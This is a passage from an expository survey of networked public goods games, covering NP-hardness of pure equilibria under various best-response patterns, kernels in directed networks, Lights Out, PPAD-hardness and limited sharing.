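Some maximal independent sets are no longer equilibria. On the path, {a,c} is not an equilibrium under the 0-or-2 pattern because b has two contributing neighbours and so wants to contribute. Contributors can also now be linked to each other. Under this pattern, each contributor in an equilibrium has either no contributing neighbours or two, so the contributors form circles or are isolated from one another.

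### Seven players with no pure equilibrium

Klimm and Stahlberg give a seven-player network that has no pure equilibrium under the 0-or-3 pattern. Players w, y and z are all linked to each other, and y and z each have two leaves.

A leaf has only one neighbour, so it contributes exactly when that neighbour doesn't. This leaves four cases:

- Neither y nor z contributes. Then w has no contributing neighbours and contributes, and so do all four leaves. Now y has three contributing neighbours, w and two leaves, and wants to contribute.
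- Both y and z contribute. Then no leaf contributes, and w, with two contributing neighbours, doesn't either. The only contributing neighbour y has is z, so y wants to stop.
- Only y contributes. Then w has one contributing neighbour and free rides, while z's leaves contribute. Now z has three contributing neighbours, y and two leaves, and wants to contribute.
- Only z contributes. This is the mirror image of the previous case, and y wants to contribute.

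In every case some player wants to change, so there is no pure equilibrium. If the players revise their choices one at a time, they can keep changing forever. Suppose y and the leaves of z are contributing. Then z starts contributing, z's leaves stop, y stops, and y's leaves start. Now z and the leaves of y are contributing, and the same moves with y and z exchanged lead back to the beginning.

The same design with one leaf each on y and z doesn't work for the 0-or-2 pattern, because w, y and z can all contribute in equilibrium, each with the other two as contributing neighbours. Klimm and Stahlberg instead use a network of six players. Three inner players are all linked to each other, and each pair of them is linked to its own outer player, who has no other neighbours. An outer player contributes exactly when both inner neighbours make the same choice.

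| Inner contributors | Outer contributors | Who wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| none | all three | each inner player, who has two contributing neighbours |
| one | the one linked to the other two inner players | the other two inner players, who have two contributing neighbours each |
| two | the one linked to both of them | the third inner player, who has two contributing neighbours |
| three | all three | each inner player, who has four contributing neighbours |

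*A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (Gilboa, 2023) gives another example for the 0-or-2 pattern: a chain of four triangles in which each triangle shares one player with the next.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Some networks have a pure equilibrium under these patterns and others don't, and telling them apart is NP-complete. Klimm and Stahlberg prove this using another NP-complete problem, in which one is given groups of three variables and must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that exactly one in each group is true. They turn each instance of this problem into a network that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the instance has a solution.

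For the 0-or-3 pattern, the main component is the seven-player network, with w also linked to some outside players. If none of these outside players contributes, the seven players have no stable combination of choices, as before. If one or two of them contribute, the seven have a stable combination in which w, y and z free ride and the four leaves contribute. If exactly three contribute, there is again no stable combination. In every equilibrium w free rides, so the seven players never affect what the outside players want to do.

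We can call this component a detector, since it rules out any equilibrium in which zero or three of the outside players contribute. It can be used in several ways:

- To make a player contribute in every equilibrium, link that player alone to a detector.
- To keep a player from contributing, link a detector to that player and to two others who must contribute. If the player contributed as well, there would be three.
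- To make two players choose alike, link both to a third player who must free ride, and link this third player to two players who must contribute. If just one of the original two contributed, the third player would have three contributing neighbours and would want to contribute.

Each group in the puzzle becomes a triangle of three players, one for each variable, with a detector linked to all three. The detector rules out equilibria in which none or all of the three contribute. Two contributors are also impossible, because each would have one contributing neighbour and want to stop. One contributor is stable, so exactly one player in each triangle contributes in equilibrium. If a variable appears in several groups, the third device makes its players choose the same action. Any equilibrium then gives a solution to the puzzle, in which the true variables are those whose players contribute,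 and any solution gives an equilibrium.

The network's size grows only polynomially with the puzzle's size, which completes the proof. Klimm and Stahlberg use similar components to prove NP-completeness for every pattern in which players contribute exactly when 0 or k + 1 of their neighbours do, where k ≥ 1.

### From different players to identical ones

The first hardness results allowed players to differ. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studied games in which each player chooses whether to contribute and has their own cost and benefit function. The benefit function can have any shape as long as it never decreases. Even with two players, some of these games resemble matching pennies and have no pure equilibrium.

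They also showed that differences in cost alone can rule out a pure equilibrium on a path of three players. Suppose the players on the path a-b-c all value the first three units within reach at 1, 2 and 0.5, but contributing costs 1.5 for a, 1 for b and 0.5 for c. Then c always contributes. Player a's cost is above the value of the first unit but below that of the second, so a contributes exactly when b does. But b already has a unit from c, so b contributes exactly when a doesn't.

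To prove NP-completeness, Yu and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a network has an independent set of at least k players. They let these players play the best-shot game and add one player who is linked to all of them. Suppose the new player wants to contribute when at least one neighbour does but fewer than k do. If the new player contributed, everyone else would free ride, and the new player would then want to stop. So the new player free rides in every equilibrium, and the contributors among the others form a maximal independent set. The new player wants to free ride only if this set has at least k members. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the original network has an independent set of at least k players.

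An early version of their paper also claimed a hardness result for identical players. Yang and Wang (2021) dispute the proof in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*. The proof was meant to detect whether a network contains κ players who are all linked to each other. As they describe it, the proof adds M players linked to everyone, and all players are indifferent when exactly κ − 1 + M neighbours contribute and prefer to free ride otherwise. They object that each original player who contributes needs only κ − 1 contributing neighbours among the original players. For κ = 3, four players in a circle meet this condition, although no three of them are all linked to each other.

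On this description, the objection seems to overlook the added players. With four contributors in the circle, each added player would have M + 3 contributing neighbours instead of the required M + 2, so would want to stop contributing. The revised version of Yu and colleagues' paper nevertheless credits the theorem to Yang and Wang, who gave a new proof.

In the new proof, contributing costs 2, and each unit within reach is worth 1 except the fourth, which is worth 2. A player is indifferent about contributing when exactly three neighbours contribute, and otherwise prefers to free ride. Free riders never have a reason to change, so a group can be the contributors in an equilibrium if and only if each member has exactly three neighbours in the group. Deciding whether a network contains such a group is NP-hard.

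This proof relies on ties, where a player is indifferent between contributing and free riding. If indifferent players always contributed, a free rider with exactly three neighbours in the group would want to join. If they always free rode, nobody would contribute. Gilboa and Nisan therefore asked whether the problem stays hard when players always have a single best response.

### Equilibria in which someone contributes

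In Yang and Wang's game, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. The same is true for any best-response pattern that starts with 0, since nobody wants to be the first to contribute. For these patterns, the question is whether there is also a non-trivial equilibrium, in which at least one player contributes. If the pattern starts with 1, every equilibrium is non-trivial.

Gilboa and Nisan proved that this question is NP-complete for the pattern 0,1,0,0,..., in which a player contributes when exactly one neighbour does. In an equilibrium, contributors therefore come in linked pairs, and every free rider has either no contributing neighbours or at least two. If all players are linked to each other, any two of them can be the contributors. A path has a non-trivial equilibrium only if its number of players leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and a circle only if its number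 of players is a multiple of 3. The path of four, the star and the double star have no non-trivial equilibrium. On the star, if the centre contributed, all four leaves would too, and the centre would then want to stop.

Copying players extends the result to every other pattern that starts with 0, contains at least one 1 and eventually stays at 0. Let N be the largest number of contributing neighbours at which a player still contributes. The construction replaces each player with N copies and links every copy of a player to every copy of that player's neighbours. All copies of one player have the same neighbours, so they make the same choice in equilibrium, and everyone's number of contributing neighbours is a multiple of N. Players contribute when that number is N and free ride when it is 0 or at least 2N. Each group of copies therefore behaves like one player with the pattern 0,1,0,0,...

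Patterns that stay at 1 once they reach it are much easier, because they make the players' choices strategic complements. The procedure for such games starts with everyone contributing and finds a non-trivial equilibrium whenever one exists.

### Every finite pattern

Gilboa completed the classification for identical players and finite patterns, which are those with only finitely many ones. If such a pattern starts with 1 and is decreasing, every network has a pure equilibrium. If it starts with 1 but returns to 1 even once after a 0, deciding whether a network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

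The 0-or-2 pattern was one of two cases that Gilboa and Nisan had left open. Gilboa settled it, as did Klimm and Stahlberg independently. Gilboa then reduced most of the remaining patterns to ones already known to be hard. One method uses the copying trick with two copies of each player. Everyone then has an even number of contributing neighbours in equilibrium, so only the pattern's entries for 0, 2, 4, ... contributing neighbours matter. If those entries form a hard pattern, the original pattern is hard too.

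This doesn't help with the 0-or-3 pattern, because its entries for even numbers are 1,0,0,..., which is the best-shot pattern. For cases like this, Gilboa attaches extra players to the network so that every original player gains exactly one neighbour who always contributes. A player with two contributing original neighbours now has three. The original players therefore behave as if their pattern were 0,0,1,0,0,..., which is hard because it starts with 0 and later returns to 0.

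The extra contributors could also support an outcome in which none of the original players contributes. To rule this out, Gilboa builds a version of the network for each original player in which that player must contribute. The original network has a non-trivial equilibrium exactly when at least one of these versions has an equilibrium. If a fast method existed for the 0-or-3 pattern, running it at most n times would therefore answer the original question.

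The classification of infinite patterns remained open, although Gilboa's proof for the 0-or-2 pattern covers some of them. The proof uses networks in which nobody has more than six neighbours, so the same result holds for any pattern that begins 1,0,1,0,0,0,0.

### The endlessly alternating pattern

Under the infinite pattern 1,0,1,0,1,0,..., a player contributes if an even number of neighbours contribute and free rides otherwise. Every undirected network has a pure equilibrium under this pattern, even though no other pattern rises and falls more often.

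Let xᵥ be 1 if player v contributes and 0 otherwise. Adding xᵥ to the number of v's contributing neighbours gives an odd number in both cases, so the equilibrium condition is

xᵥ + (sum of xᵤ over v's neighbours u) = 1

for every player v, where the arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In matrix form, this is (A + I)x = 1, where A is the adjacency matrix. Solving linear equations is fast, so we can quickly find an equilibrium.

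This system also describes Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button's light and its neighbours' lights on or off. If all the lights start on, a set of presses turns them all off exactly when it switches each light an odd number of times. The buttons to press are therefore the contributors in an equilibrium. Klaus Sutner proved in 1989 that such a set of presses exists on every undirected graph, as *Extremal Graphs for the Lights Out Problem* (Codsi, Cristancho and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

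A system of linear equations modulo 2 has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. Suppose we add the equations for a set Z of players, and everything on the left cancels. For a member v of Z, the variable xᵥ appears once in v's own equation and once in the equation of each neighbour in Z. These terms cancel only if there is an even number of them, so v has an odd number of neighbours in Z. Adding up these numbers of neighbours over all members of Z counts each link within Z twice, so the total is even. A sum of odd numbers is even only if there is an even number of them, so Z has an even number of members. The right-hand sides therefore add up to 0, and 0 = 1 can't arise.

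The counting step requires links to run both ways. On directed networks, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even for the best-shot pattern.

The alternating game always has an equilibrium but has no potential function. On a path of three players a-b-c, suppose only a and c contribute. Then b starts because two neighbours contribute, a stops because b contributes, b stops because only c still contributes, and a starts again because b doesn't contribute. These four improving moves return the players to where they began. In the only equilibrium, b contributes alone, and this sequence never reaches it.

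Boyles (2022) notes in *Resolution to Sutner's Conjecture* that the number of solutions is 2^d, where d is the dimension of the kernel of A + I (the set of all z with (A + I)z = 0). On a triangle d = 2, so there are four equilibria. In three of them one player contributes alone, and in the fourth all three contribute. Codsi and colleagues show that there is a single solution exactly when the network has an odd number of matchings. A matching is a set of links in which no two share a player, and the empty set counts as one. The path of four players has five matchings (the empty set, three single links and one pair), and its only equilibrium is {a,d}. Finding a solution with the fewest contributors is NP-complete in general, a result that *New versions of the all-ones problem* credits to Sutner.

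Truncating the alternating pattern can remove a network's only equilibrium. In the six-player network with an inner triangle, everyone has two or four neighbours, so everyone contributing is an equilibrium under the alternating pattern. It is also the only one, since Codsi and colleagues give this graph as an example in which pressing every button is the only solution. Under the 0-or-2 pattern, an inner player with four contributing neighbours free rides instead, and the network has no equilibrium.

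If nobody has more than three neighbours, however, the two patterns give the same best responses, so Sutner's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium for the 0-or-2 pattern. Any counterexample must therefore include a player with at least four neighbours. Klimm and Stahlberg point out that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every alternating pattern that returns to 1 at least once and later stays at 0. Such patterns can match the endless one for any finite number of entries.

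### Networks on which the question stays easy

Even with arbitrary patterns, the structure of the network can make it easy to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. For example, a pure equilibrium always exists if all players are identical and everyone is linked to everyone else. We can find one by having players start contributing one at a time until the next player doesn't want to. All non-contributors then have the same number of contributing neighbours as that player, so they free ride too. Each contributor has one fewer, which is the number the last contributor had when they chose to contribute, so all contributors want to continue.

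Yu and colleagues extend this argument to players who share a benefit function but have different costs, by letting those with lower costs start contributing first. In the three-player example above, adding a link between a and c restores an equilibrium. Player c starts, then b, and a stays out because a third unit is worth only 0.5. If benefit functions differ too, a complete network may have no equilibrium. A computer can still quickly decide whether one exists by checking each possible number of contributors, since that number determines which players are willing to contribute and which are willing to free ride.

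Yu and colleagues also give a fast method for trees, which works from the leaves to the root. For each player and the next player towards the root, it records which pairs of choices let everyone further out play a best response. At the root, it either finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists.

Yang and Wang cover both trees and complete networks with one method. They group players who are linked to each other and share all their other neighbours, and treat each group as a single vertex. If the resulting network is a forest, a similar procedure decides in polynomial time whether a pure equilibrium exists.

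They also give a polynomial method for networks of bounded treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Maiti and Dey (2020), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game*, give a method whose number of steps grows like Δ raised to a multiple of the treewidth, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any player has. It is practical when both quantities are small. They also show that if Δ can grow with the network, then, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can keep the power of n in its running time fixed as the treewidth rises.

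Other measures are more useful:

- If removing a few links turns the network into a forest, we can try all four combinations of choices for the two players at the ends of each removed link, and use the tree method for the rest. With r removed links, this takes about 4^r runs.
- If a small set of players includes at least one end of every link, and nobody is ever indifferent, we can try every combination of choices for that set. Everyone else has neighbours only in the set, so their best responses follow at once. With s players in the set, there are 2^s combinations to check.
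- If only a few links are missing from a complete network, Maiti and Dey show that the question is easy as well.

They also prove that identical players always have a pure equilibrium on paths, circles and complete bipartite networks.

Maiti and Dey show that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even if everyone has exactly three neighbours and there are only two kinds of player. One kind contributes unless all three neighbours do, and the other contributes if at least one neighbour does. As more neighbours contribute, the first kind's wish to contribute only falls and the second kind's only rises. If all players were of the same kind, a pure equilibrium would always exist, because the first kind's pattern is decreasing and players of the second kind could all contribute.

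The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in which each clause has three terms and each variable appears twice as itself and twice negated. Each variable becomes two linked players of the first kind, one for the variable and one for its negation. Each clause becomes a player of the second kind, linked to the players for its terms. In every equilibrium all the clause players contribute, so exactly one of each variable's two players does too. Each clause player needs a contributing neighbour, so each clause contains a true term.

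For identical players, Maiti and Dey prove NP-completeness even if nobody has more than nine neighbours.

These results concern the hardest networks, and players may still come close to an equilibrium on others. Yu and colleagues simulated games on a Facebook network in which some players had rising marginal benefits and others had falling ones. They let players take turns best-responding, repeated this several times, and kept the outcome in which the most any player could gain by deviating was smallest. In most games, no player could gain much by deviating from that outcome. When all players were of the same type, the procedure always found an exact equilibrium.

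## One-way links: where pure equilibria can disappear

Many benefits flow in only one direction. A city that cleans up a river helps the cities downstream but not those upstream. Richefort and Point (2010), in *Governing a Common-Pool Resource in a Directed Network*, study cities in a river basin that contribute to conserving its wetlands. They find that many, but not all, networks with one-way links have an equilibrium in which some players make the maximum effort.

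A directed network represents such links by arrows, but papers differ in which way the arrows point. Here, Ann → Ben means Ann can use Ben's contribution, and we call Ben one of Ann's providers. Huang and colleagues draw arrows this way. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2021) has arrows from providers to users, so we reverse the arrows when we state its results. A mutual link is a pair of arrows, one in each direction. An undirected network is a directed network in which every link is mutual.

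### A triangle with no pure equilibrium

In a best-shot game with the arrows Ann → Ben → Carol → Ann, each player has one provider and contributes exactly when that provider doesn't.

- If Ann contributes, Carol free rides. Ben then has no access and contributes, so Ann wants to stop.
- If Ann doesn't contribute, Carol does. Ben then free rides, which leaves Ann without access, so she wants to start.

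So there is no pure equilibrium, and the same is true of every directed cycle with an odd number of players. Each player must do the opposite of their provider, so the choices have to alternate around the cycle, which is possible only if the number of players is even. An even cycle has two pure equilibria, and in each one every second player contributes.

The triangle does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player contributes with probability 1 − c. Players are indifferent because contributing gives a certain payoff of 1 − c, while free riding gives access with probability 1 − c and so has the same expected payoff. If c = ½, the probability that nobody contributes is 1/8.

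If players can choose any amount, as in the Bramoullé-Kranton model, the same triangle has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which each player gives e*/2. If Ann gave nothing, Carol would give e*, Ben would give nothing, and Ann would then want to give e*. So everyone must give something, and each player's amount and their provider's must add up to e*. This holds for all three pairs only if each player gives e*/2.

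*Public goods in directed networks* (López-Pintado, 2013) also studies a public good in a network where information flows one way. It relates equilibrium outcomes to the distribution of out-degrees, the number of outgoing links each player has. It compares distributions by stochastic dominance, where one distribution dominates another if, for every number d, its share of players with more than d outgoing links is at least as large.

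### Which step of the undirected proofs fails

The proof from Brouwer's theorem still works because it needs only continuous best responses. The direct construction fails at the step from "maximal independent" to "dominating". If a set of players is maximal independent, every outsider has a link to some member. On an undirected network, the outsider can use that member's contribution, but a one-way link may only let the member use the outsider's.

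In the triangle, Ann alone is a maximal independent set, since Ben and Carol are both linked to her. Carol can use Ann's contribution, but Ben can't. Adding Ben to the set doesn't help, because Ann could then use his contribution and would want to stop contributing.

The potential function for the best-shot game fails for the same reason. If Ben starts contributing while Ann contributes, he gains, but the number of contributors minus twice the number of links between them falls from 1 to 0. No other potential can work either, because improving moves can form a cycle:

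| Move | Contributors afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | Ann |
| Ben starts | Ann, Ben |
| Ann stops | Ben |
| Carol starts | Ben, Carol |
| Ben stops | Carol |
| Ann starts | Ann, Carol |
| Carol stops | Ann |

### Kernels

A kernel of a directed network is a set K of players with no arrows between its members and at least one arrow into K from every player outside it. Huang and colleagues prove that the contributors in any specialized equilibrium form a kernel, and that every kernel gives a specialized equilibrium.

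Suppose the members of K give e* and everyone else gives nothing. A member wants to give e* exactly when none of their providers contributes, so all members want to give e* exactly when there are no arrows inside K. An outsider wants to give nothing exactly when at least one of their providers gives e*, that is, when the outsider has an arrow into K. The same argument shows that kernels are the sets of contributors in the pure equilibria of the best-shot game.

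The idea of a kernel predates these games. *More on discrete convexity* (2023) traces it to Charles Bouton's 1901 analysis of Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps. If positions are vertices and legal moves are arrows, the kernel contains the losing positions for the player about to move. Every move from such a position leaves the kernel, and the opponent can always move back into it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the definition to all directed graphs in 1944.

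Kernels also appear in logic. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) treats each vertex as the claim that every vertex it points to is false. An assignment of truth values is consistent exactly when the true claims form a kernel. The directed triangle has no kernel, so its three claims form a paradox.

### When a kernel exists

If a finite network has no directed cycles, it has exactly one kernel. Some player must have no providers, since otherwise we could follow the arrows until we returned to a player we had already visited. A player without providers has to contribute, and everyone who can use that contribution has to free ride. We can remove all these players and repeat the argument until nobody is left. Every choice is forced, so the kernel is unique.

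The path, the star and the double star have no directed cycles when all their links are one-way, so the arrows determine who contributes:

| Network | Arrows | Only kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Path | a → b → c → d | {b,d} |
| Path | b → a, b → c, c → d | {a,d} |
| Star | each leaf → centre | centre |
| Star | centre → each leaf | four leaves |
| Double star | each leaf → its hub, I → J | J and I's leaves |
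| Double star | each hub → its leaves, I → J | six leaves |

Huang and colleagues use the same elimination procedure on networks with cycles. They also remove players whose contributions nobody can use, since these players' choices don't affect anyone else. One of their examples has eight players, five of them in a directed cycle. One player on the cycle can use the contribution of an outsider who has no providers, so the player on the cycle free rides, which breaks the cycle. The procedure ends with two players joined by a mutual link. Either of them can be the one who contributes, so the network has two kernels.

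Moses Richardson proved in 1946 that every finite network without odd directed cycles has a kernel. A short proof uses strongly connected groups, in which each player can reach every other by following arrows.

1. Find a strongly connected group that no arrow leaves. If it has only one player, that player contributes.
2. Otherwise, pick a member s and divide the group according to whether it takes an even or an odd number of arrows to get from s to each member. No member can be in both classes, because an even route and an odd route, each completed by the same route back to s, would give a closed walk of odd length, and this would contain an odd directed cycle. Every arrow in the group therefore goes from one class to the other. Since each member has at least one provider, either class is a kernel of the group.
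3. Let one class contribute. Remove the whole group and everyone else who can use these contributions, then repeat the procedure with the remaining players.

The absence of odd cycles is sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary. If a fourth player joins the directed triangle and the other three can all use that player's contribution, the fourth player can contribute alone. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) gives a similar example with a cycle of five. Pierre Duchet showed in 1980 that a kernel also exists if every odd directed cycle includes at least two mutual links. Another condition uses chords, which are arrows that join players on a cycle but are not part of it. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) extends an earlier theorem that requires each odd cycle to have two chords pointing to consecutive players.

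These results need a finite network or some other restriction. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* describes an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo with no cycles and no kernel. In the best-shot game, this is an infinite line of players, each of whom can use the contributions of everyone further along. If one player contributed in equilibrium, nobody later in the line would contribute. But then the next player would have no contribution to use and would want to contribute. So no player can contribute in equilibrium, and there is no equilibrium without contributions either, because everyone would then want to contribute.

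Large random networks usually do have a kernel. Huang and colleagues cite a 1990 theorem by Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega that if each possible arrow appears independently with the same fixed probability, the probability of a kernel approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Such networks usually contain many odd directed cycles, so Richardson's theorem doesn't explain this result. A set of players is a kernel if there are no arrows between its members and each outsider has an arrow into it. If each arrow has a probability of ½, the expected number of kernels is about 2.5 with 20 players, 5.7 with 100 and 25 with 1,000. These averages make the result more plausible, but they don't by themselves prove that most networks have a kernel.

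### Making links mutual

Turning one-way links into mutual ones never destroys a specialized equilibrium. Members of a kernel have no links to each other in either direction, so the change adds none between them. Outsiders keep their links into the kernel. The set is therefore still a kernel.

If every link is mutual, the kernels are the maximal independent sets. Huang and colleagues point out that we can therefore find all the kernels of a directed network by listing the maximal independent sets of its undirected version and keeping those that every outsider has an arrow into. The directed triangle has three such sets to check, each with one player, and none is a kernel. Adding a single arrow, from Ben to Ann, creates a kernel, because Ben and Carol can then both use Ann's contribution.

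Making links mutual can break equilibria in which players share the effort. If all the links in the triangle become mutual, a player who gives e*/2 receives e* from the other two and wants to stop contributing.

Huang and colleagues conclude that making links mutual is unambiguously good for welfare. If a specialized equilibrium survives the change, contributions stay the same and some free riders may gain access to more of them, so the total payoff can't fall. But the change can also create worse equilibria and make the original one unstable.

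In a star where the four leaves can use the centre's contribution but the centre can't use theirs, the only equilibrium is for the centre to contribute alone. After a small disturbance, the centre returns to e* in the first round and the leaves return to contributing nothing in the second. Making the links mutual doesn't change anyone's payoff in this equilibrium, since the leaves contribute nothing. But it creates the undirected star, which also has an equilibrium in which the leaves contribute instead. Only that second equilibrium is stable under small disturbances, although its total payoff is lower in the logarithmic example.

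### When players reach an equilibrium

One-way links rule out the quadratic potential, even after rescaling, so convergence has to be proved another way. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, let players choose how much to give and respond one at a time. In the directed triangle with e* = 1, a player responds to 0 with 1 and to 1 with 0. If each player starts at 0 or 1, they can never reach the equilibrium in which each gives ½, whatever order they move in.

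This changes if a provider's unit is worth only δ < 1 units to the recipient. The equilibrium amount is then 1/(1 + δ). Suppose δ = 0.9, nobody gives anything at first, and Ann, Carol and Ben take turns in that order. Ann gives 1, Carol 0.1, Ben 0.91 and Ann 0.18. Later contributions converge to the equilibrium amount of about 0.53.

More generally, let hᵢⱼ be what a unit from j is worth to i. Bayer and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if every eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values |hᵢⱼ| is below 1 in absolute value. Players then converge to it whatever order they move in, as long as everyone keeps getting turns. For example, the condition holds if each player i's providers have values hᵢⱼ that add up to less than 1.

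It also holds on every network without directed cycles, however large the values are. Along a river, the city furthest upstream has no providers, so its contribution never changes after its first turn. The next city settles at its first turn after that, and so on downstream.

### How hard equilibria are to find

Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that deciding whether a directed network has a kernel is NP-complete. A short proof of hardness uses the directed triangle. As before, it starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause in a list true.

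- For each variable p, add one player for p and one for not-p, with a mutual link between them. They have no other providers, so exactly one of them contributes in equilibrium.
- For each clause, add a directed triangle. Let all three of its players use the contributions of the players for the terms in that clause.

If at least one term in a clause is true, all three players in its triangle have access to the good and free ride. If none is true, they can get the good only from each other, and no combination of their choices is stable. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

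Papadimitriou and Peng gave another proof of NP-completeness for the best-shot game. They also determined when finding a pure equilibrium is hard for more general payoffs.

A mixed equilibrium always exists, so the problem is to find one, not to decide whether there is one. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". Its standard problem uses a directed graph made up of separate paths and cycles, where each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist because a finite path has two ends. A computer can quickly look up the arrows at any vertex, but the graph may have exponentially many vertices, so following the path can take far too long.

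PPAD contains the problems that a fast method can translate into the End-of-the-Line problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in PPAD. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of the best-shot game on a directed network is PPAD-hard, and that finding a pure equilibrium is also PPAD-hard when players can choose any amount. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a pure equilibrium exists, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find it. On undirected networks, the greedy procedure finds a pure equilibrium in at most n rounds.

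Finding an approximate equilibrium can still be hard. Suppose players may use any action whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. Nobody can gain more than c by switching if everyone contributes, or more than 1 − c if nobody does, so we can achieve an ε equal to the smaller of c and 1 − c without any calculation. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* proves that guaranteeing any smaller ε on all directed networks is PPAD-hard.

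Better guarantees are possible if each player has few providers. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) shows how to find an exact equilibrium when everyone has at most one provider. For two providers and c = ½, it reduces the error from ½ to about 0.12. The paper also achieves an error of 4/27, or about 0.15, for any number of providers and any cost, but only under a weaker requirement that limits how much a player's average payoff falls short of the best possible.

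### Limited sharing along one-way links

*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) combines one-way links with a limit on sharing. Each contributor must share with k of the players who can use their contribution, or with all of them if there are fewer than k. On undirected networks, a pure equilibrium always exists under limited sharing. In the directed triangle, only one other player can use each player's contribution, so the limit has no effect and there is still no pure equilibrium.

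When k = 1, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, but a fast method exists for strongly connected networks. A strongly connected network with at least two players has a pure equilibrium exactly when some group with an even number of players is itself strongly connected. A single mutual link is enough, because the two players it connects form such a group. If we add Ben → Ann to the triangle, Ann and Carol can both contribute and share with Ben.

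Directed triangles again make the general problem hard. When only one player in a triangle can use contributions from outside it, the triangle has a stable combination of choices only if some outside contributor shares with that player. Deligkas and colleagues use this to encode an NP-complete problem about dividing a network into stars. They show that, for every k ≥ 2, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even on strongly connected networks.

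Mixed equilibria also become harder to find at k = 2. When k = 1, each player picks one person to share with if they contribute. A player nobody picked contributes, and the person they picked free rides. We remove both and repeat until only directed cycles remain, where everyone contributes with probability 1 − c. For k ≥ 2, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard, because the problem is already hard on networks where at most two people can use any player's contribution.

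Deligkas and colleagues also measure how wasteful pure equilibria can be. The price of anarchy is the upper limit, over all networks that have a pure equilibrium, of the ratio between the number of contributors in the worst pure equilibrium and the smallest number who could serve everyone. Here it is k + 1. The ratio can't be higher because at most n players can contribute, and serving everyone takes at least n/(k + 1) contributors. It gets close to k + 1 in a large network where everyone is linked to everyone else and all but k players contribute, each sharing with the same k free riders. With 30 players and k = 2, this equilibrium has 28 contributors, although ten would be enough. All the links in this example are mutual, so one-way links don't cause the waste.

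The price of stability is the same ratio for the best pure equilibrium. Suppose k = 2 and a root player can share with two others, each of whom can share with two more. The root has no providers, so it contributes and shares with both middle players. They then don't contribute, so the four players at the bottom have to. This is the only pure equilibrium, and it has five contributors, although the root and the two middle players could serve everyone. In larger such trees, the ratio approaches k. Deligkas and colleagues prove that the price of stability is between k and k + 1/(k + 1), and conjecture that it is exactly k. They prove this for k = 1, so in that case, whenever a pure equilibrium exists, the best one has as few contributors as possible.
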